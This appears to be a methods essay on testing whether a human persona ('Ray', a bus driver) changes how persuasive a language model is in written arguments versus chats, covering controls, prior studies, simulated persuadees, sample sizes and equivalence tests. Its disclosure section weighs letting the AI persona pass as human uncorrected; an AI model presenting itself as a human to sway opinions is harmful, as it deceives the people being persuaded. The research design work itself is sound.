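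An interaction in points can appear even when the Ray persona reduces the effect by the same percentage in both formats. If it removed 30% in both, the written argument's effect would fall from 7 points to 4.9, a loss of 2.1, and the chat's from 10 to 7, a loss of 3. The interaction would be −0.9 points. The experimenter should therefore decide before the study whether "carries over" means losing the same number of points or the same share.

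Half of the control group should read an unrelated text, and the other half should chat about an unrelated topic. Argyle and colleagues did this with board games. The persona effects and the interaction don't depend on the controls, because any drift within a format cancels out. The format effect does depend on them if chatting itself changes how people answer. Any statement about shares also depends on the controls.

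### The closest experiments so far

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) comes closest to this design. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. They then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on Telegram, a messaging app. The arguments came from a person for half of the participants and from a GPT-4 bot for the rest, with 50 people in each of the four groups.

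People changed 18.4% of their answers after reading the bot's paragraphs and 19.2% after chatting with it. With human partners, the figures were 21.2% and 23.6%. None of the differences was significant. But the bot had an invented name, gender and occupation in both formats, so the study covers only cells b and d, the ones with a persona.

It is also too small to settle even that comparison. If we treat each answer as independent, the bot's gain of 0.8 percentage points from chatting has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to 8 points. It also had no control group, and the bot's opinions were random, so a changed answer did not necessarily move towards the bot's view.

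Two larger studies gave a chatbot a partisan identity but did not include written arguments. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) independently varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party with one that debated cats and dogs. Persona and topic changed together in the second study, so its results can't isolate the persona's effect.

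### Running the test

1. Choose about 20 issues on which average agreement is near the middle of the scale. Have the model argue for half of the proposals and against the other half, with the same split in every cell.
2. Write one basic prompt with the issue, the side and the goal of persuading. Add Ray's description in his two cells and the instructions for chatting in the two chat cells, and change nothing else.
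3. Try out the prompts. Check that the model stays in character, that it doesn't refuse, and that readers notice Ray.
4. Publish the analysis plan, including the main comparison, the sample size and the rule for refusals.
5. Ask each participant several questions about one issue, answered from 0 to 100, and only then assign them at random to one of the four cells or a control group.
6. Repeat the questions straight after the argument or chat. Then ask everyone, including people who never met Ray, what they think the writer does for a living and whether the writer was human.
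7. Compare everyone in the group they were assigned to, adjusting for their first answers. For people who left early, check whether the result changes if their opinions stayed the same.
8. Ask the opinion questions again a month later.

Step 7 also applies to chats in which the model refuses. The main result should include these chats, with the refusal rate reported beside it. A model may refuse more often with some people than with others, so removing the chats could leave groups that are no longer comparable. Refusals are easier to handle with written arguments, because the experimenter can see them before any participant does.

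### Matching length or leaving it free

A persona can make a model write less even if nobody asks it to. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), comments from an AI without a persona averaged 79 words. With personas, they averaged 36, close to the human average of 34. If the Ray persona has a similar effect, a test that doesn't fix length would mix the effect of the persona with the effect of writing half as much.

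If the test is meant to show what happens when a campaign uses Ray, the bus driver persona, message length should be left free, because writing short messages is part of the persona. Matching length across the two conditions is better for finding out whether Ray's identity affects persuasion, though he may no longer be convincing as a bus driver if he writes as much as a policy analyst.

Researchers can answer both questions by adding a group that reads arguments written without a persona but as short as Ray's. Suppose the full-length free argument shifts residents by 7 points, the short one by 6.2 and Ray's by 6. Of the 1 point lost, 0.8 comes from length and 0.2 from everything else about Ray. The chat needs a similar group, with the model's typing speed also limited if Ray types slowly.

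### Human or simulated persuadees

The evidence from 2026 suggests that simulated persuadees are poor substitutes for people in a comparison this fine, although they would make the test cheap enough to repeat with every new model. Boredom would not affect their responses, and the experimenter could give each one the same starting opinion in all four cells.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the ChangeMyView forum. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No people did the same task, and a stranger's reaction is hard to predict, so people might not have done much better.

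More worryingly, the models were persuaded by different things than the real posters were. Replies with new content were more likely to persuade the posters but less likely to persuade the models. Emphatic words such as "certainly" helped persuade the posters but made no clear difference to the models. If Ray's argument sounds more certain than the free one, or includes details only a driver would know, simulated residents may underestimate how persuasive it would be to real ones.

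In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had six models simulate each of 391 participants in the UK. The participants had given their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Five of the six models showed no significant bias in the final views when they were given a person's real starting view, but all six failed when they had to generate the starting view from the person's demographics and personality.

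Even the nonsignificant errors matter here. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by an average of 0.058 of a step on a five-step scale, or about 1.5 points out of 100. That error would cancel out if it were the same for Ray and the free argument, but the study doesn't show that it would be. The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing, a task close to the one they would have in the crossed test.

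The choice of simulated persuadee can greatly change how persuaders rank. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models with a trivial persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The trivial persuader ranked second out of six with an ordinary simulated persuadee, but last with one that had a fixed set of related beliefs and updated them by rules of probability.

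The second version is more promising, but the evidence for it is limited. A language model, rather than people, judged how human this version seemed. It was also only slightly better than the ordinary version at reproducing real people's final beliefs.

Zhuang and colleagues found that success rates ranged from about 5% to 100% depending on the benchmark, the strategy and the model playing the persuadee. Yet on their own benchmark, three persuasion strategies ranked in the same order with all three persuadee models. Rankings from simulated persuadees may therefore be consistent even when the success rates mean little, but this consistency doesn't show that tests with people would produce the same ranking.

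Simulated participants are still useful for the trial run in step 3. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having them explain their reasoning so that researchers can find questions that different groups might interpret differently. To use them beyond the trial run, an experimenter would first have to check them against people, an approach that *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls "validate-then-simulate". For this test, they would have to reproduce the human persona effect and interaction on several issues, not just the average attitude shift.

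### What to tell people about the writer

The simplest honest approach is to tell all participants that an AI wrote the text. Havin and Kleinman told participants in advance whether their partner was a bot, partly because people who discovered halfway through that they were talking to a bot might lose interest. But this disclosure makes Ray an openly fictional bus driver, which is a different persona from a bus driver who passes as human.

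If the experimenter says nothing, Ray's claim to be human goes uncorrected. But if it makes people resist him more in the chat and not on paper, as Tomaino's experiments suggest, that alone could produce a statistical interaction.

Who participants think they are talking to can also affect whether they are willing to talk. Lira Luttges and colleagues had American partisans choose between a three-minute conversation with someone from the other party and spending time thinking about their own death. On average, they would accept 9.7 minutes of thinking about death to avoid talking to a person, but only 5.1 minutes to avoid talking to an AI. So if participants can leave a chat early, believing that Ray is real could change who stays.

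The best compromise is to tell all participants that the writer may be a person or an AI, then reveal which it was at the end. To separate the effect of Ray's claim to be human from that of his job and manner of speaking, an experimenter can add one more group per format in which Ray is clearly labeled as an AI. This requires more participants.

### How many people the test needs

The sample size depends on how much opinions vary (the standard deviation, σ) and on the smallest difference worth detecting (δ). To compare two groups with a 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group is:

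n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With a standard deviation of 20 points and a difference of 2 points, this formula gives about 1,570 people per cell. The interaction combines four averages instead of two, so the 2 at the start of the formula becomes a 4, and each cell needs about 3,140 people.

| What the test should detect | People per cell | Total without controls |
|---|---|---|
| A persona effect of 2 points in one format | 1,570 | 3,140 in two cells |
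| An average persona effect of 2 points across both formats | 785 | 3,140 in four cells |
| An interaction of 2 points | 3,140 | 12,560 in four cells |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample needed, so detecting an interaction of 1 point would take about 50,000 people. That would be expensive, but Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 participants in their 2025 experiments.

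The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption. In one experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, warmth towards the other party had standard deviations of 18.5 to 22.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, but opinions on a policy could vary more. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the test would need about 2,450 people per group for a simple comparison and about 4,900 per cell for the interaction.

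Adjusting for the first rating can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes 49% of the variance, which lowers the numbers for a standard deviation of 20 points to about 800 and 1,600. The reduction can be even larger. Argyle and colleagues could detect differences of about 1.5 points with roughly 310 people per group, which implies that the changes they analysed had a standard deviation of only about 7 points. A small trial with the real questions would give a better estimate than any of these figures.

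Testing whether models rank in the same order with and without the persona takes far more people. If model A leads model B by 2 points when writing freely and the lead disappears when both play Ray, the change is a 2-point interaction. Detecting it takes about 3,140 people for each model in each condition. Testing four models in all four conditions would take about 50,000 people, so a developer might drop the chats and compare only free and persona-constrained writing.

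### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

To show that Ray makes no important difference, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before the experiment, they set a margin for differences too small to matter, in either direction. The two conditions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and the other to rule out a gain that large.

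With 1,570 people per group and a standard deviation of 20, the difference has a standard error of about 0.71 points. Suppose the margin is 2 points and Ray's argument does 0.5 points worse than the free one. The interval runs from −1.7 to 0.7, which is within the margin, so the two count as equivalent. If Ray's argument does 1.2 points worse, the interval runs from about −2.4 to 0. The loss isn't significant in an ordinary two-sided test, but equivalence hasn't been shown either, so the experimenter should report the result as inconclusive.

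The test needs about 1,710 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. It needs about 4,950 per group for the same chance if Ray is 1 point worse, because the true difference is then much closer to the margin.

The margin should depend on what people will do with the result. A margin of 2 points is reasonable if an official would take the same precautions against Ray and the free argument when their effects differ by less than that. But 2 points is nearly 30% of the free argument's 7-point effect, which is a wide margin for a claim that persuasive strength carries over. A margin of 20%, or 1.4 points, would be more convincing and require about 3,500 people per group.

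The margin makes for a fair test only if researchers choose it before seeing the data. The GPT-4 experiment with partisan roles had a combined interval of roughly −1.5 to 1.5 points, which would pass with a margin of 2 points. But its researchers hadn't set that margin, and anyone who picks it now already knows the result will pass.

### Adding preference votes

A separate group of judges can vote on the same arguments. Each judge reads two arguments for the same side of an issue, one written freely and one written as Ray, in random order, and picks the more persuasive one. If Ray's arguments get 35% of the votes and shift attitudes by 1 point less than the free ones, the two measures at least agree on which arguments are more persuasive.

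To find out whether votes can identify the better of two individual arguments, the experimenter needs many readers per argument. Suppose there are 30 free arguments whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,570 readers in the cell, about 52 people read each one. The highest correlation we could expect between the votes and the measured attitude shifts is:

√(2² / (2² + 20² / 52)) = 0.58

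Even perfect votes would get a mediocre score. With 200 readers per argument, the highest possible score rises to 0.82. The test should also compare only arguments on the same issue, because people may be easier to persuade on some issues whatever the argument.

The people being persuaded could also rate the arguments, as long as they give their final opinions first. Pohl and colleagues used this order when they asked people how convincing the Reddit comments were. But each person had read three comments on the topic, so the researchers couldn't tell how much each comment had contributed to a change of opinion. Showing each person only one argument avoids this problem.

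Chats are harder to check this way because each happens only once, with one persuadee. Judges can vote on the transcripts, but the experimenter can compare their votes with attitude shifts only by averaging over many chats.

### How the result can mislead

Some mistakes make the Ray persona seem more persuasive than it is, and others less. The table shows how each mistake changes the measured persona effect, which is negative when the persona makes the model less persuasive.

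| Problem | Change in the persona effect | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Readers don't notice Ray | Closer to zero | Make him more obvious and check again |
| The free-writing prompt is weak | Upwards, in Ray's favour | Try several prompts and keep the best |
| Ray's texts are shorter | Usually downwards, if the aim is to isolate his identity | Add a short free argument |
| Ray's refusals count as zero | Downwards | Report the refusal rate |
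| Most people already agree | Closer to zero | Choose issues with middling support |
| There is only one model or issue | Either way | Use several of each |

Readers can easily miss a persona. In the GPT-4 experiment, they named the assigned party only 46% of the time. The people who notice aren't a random group, so analysing them alone can only be a secondary check. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, an apparent effect disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The researchers suspect that the effect came partly from an instruction to be civil.

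A weak free-writing prompt could hide the entire persona effect. If Ray's prompt included an instruction to use facts and evidence and the free prompt didn't, the 2.3 points that this instruction added in the 2025 British study would outweigh a 2-point loss from the persona. The instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive, though, so the experimenter has to find the best prompt for each model. Ray's prompt should also include any advice given in the free prompt, unless it contradicts his character.

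Results from a single issue may not apply to others. In their 2026 contest between AI and people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies. An experiment on only one of those policies could have a narrow confidence interval and still poorly predict the results for the other nine.

That contest also shows how starting opinions can shrink differences. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement (the 75th), perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move. In the invented example, a ceiling that held the free chat to 8 points instead of 10 would change the persona effect in the chat from −3 to −1. The interaction would disappear, because Ray would seem to reduce the model's persuasiveness as much on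 paper as in a chat.
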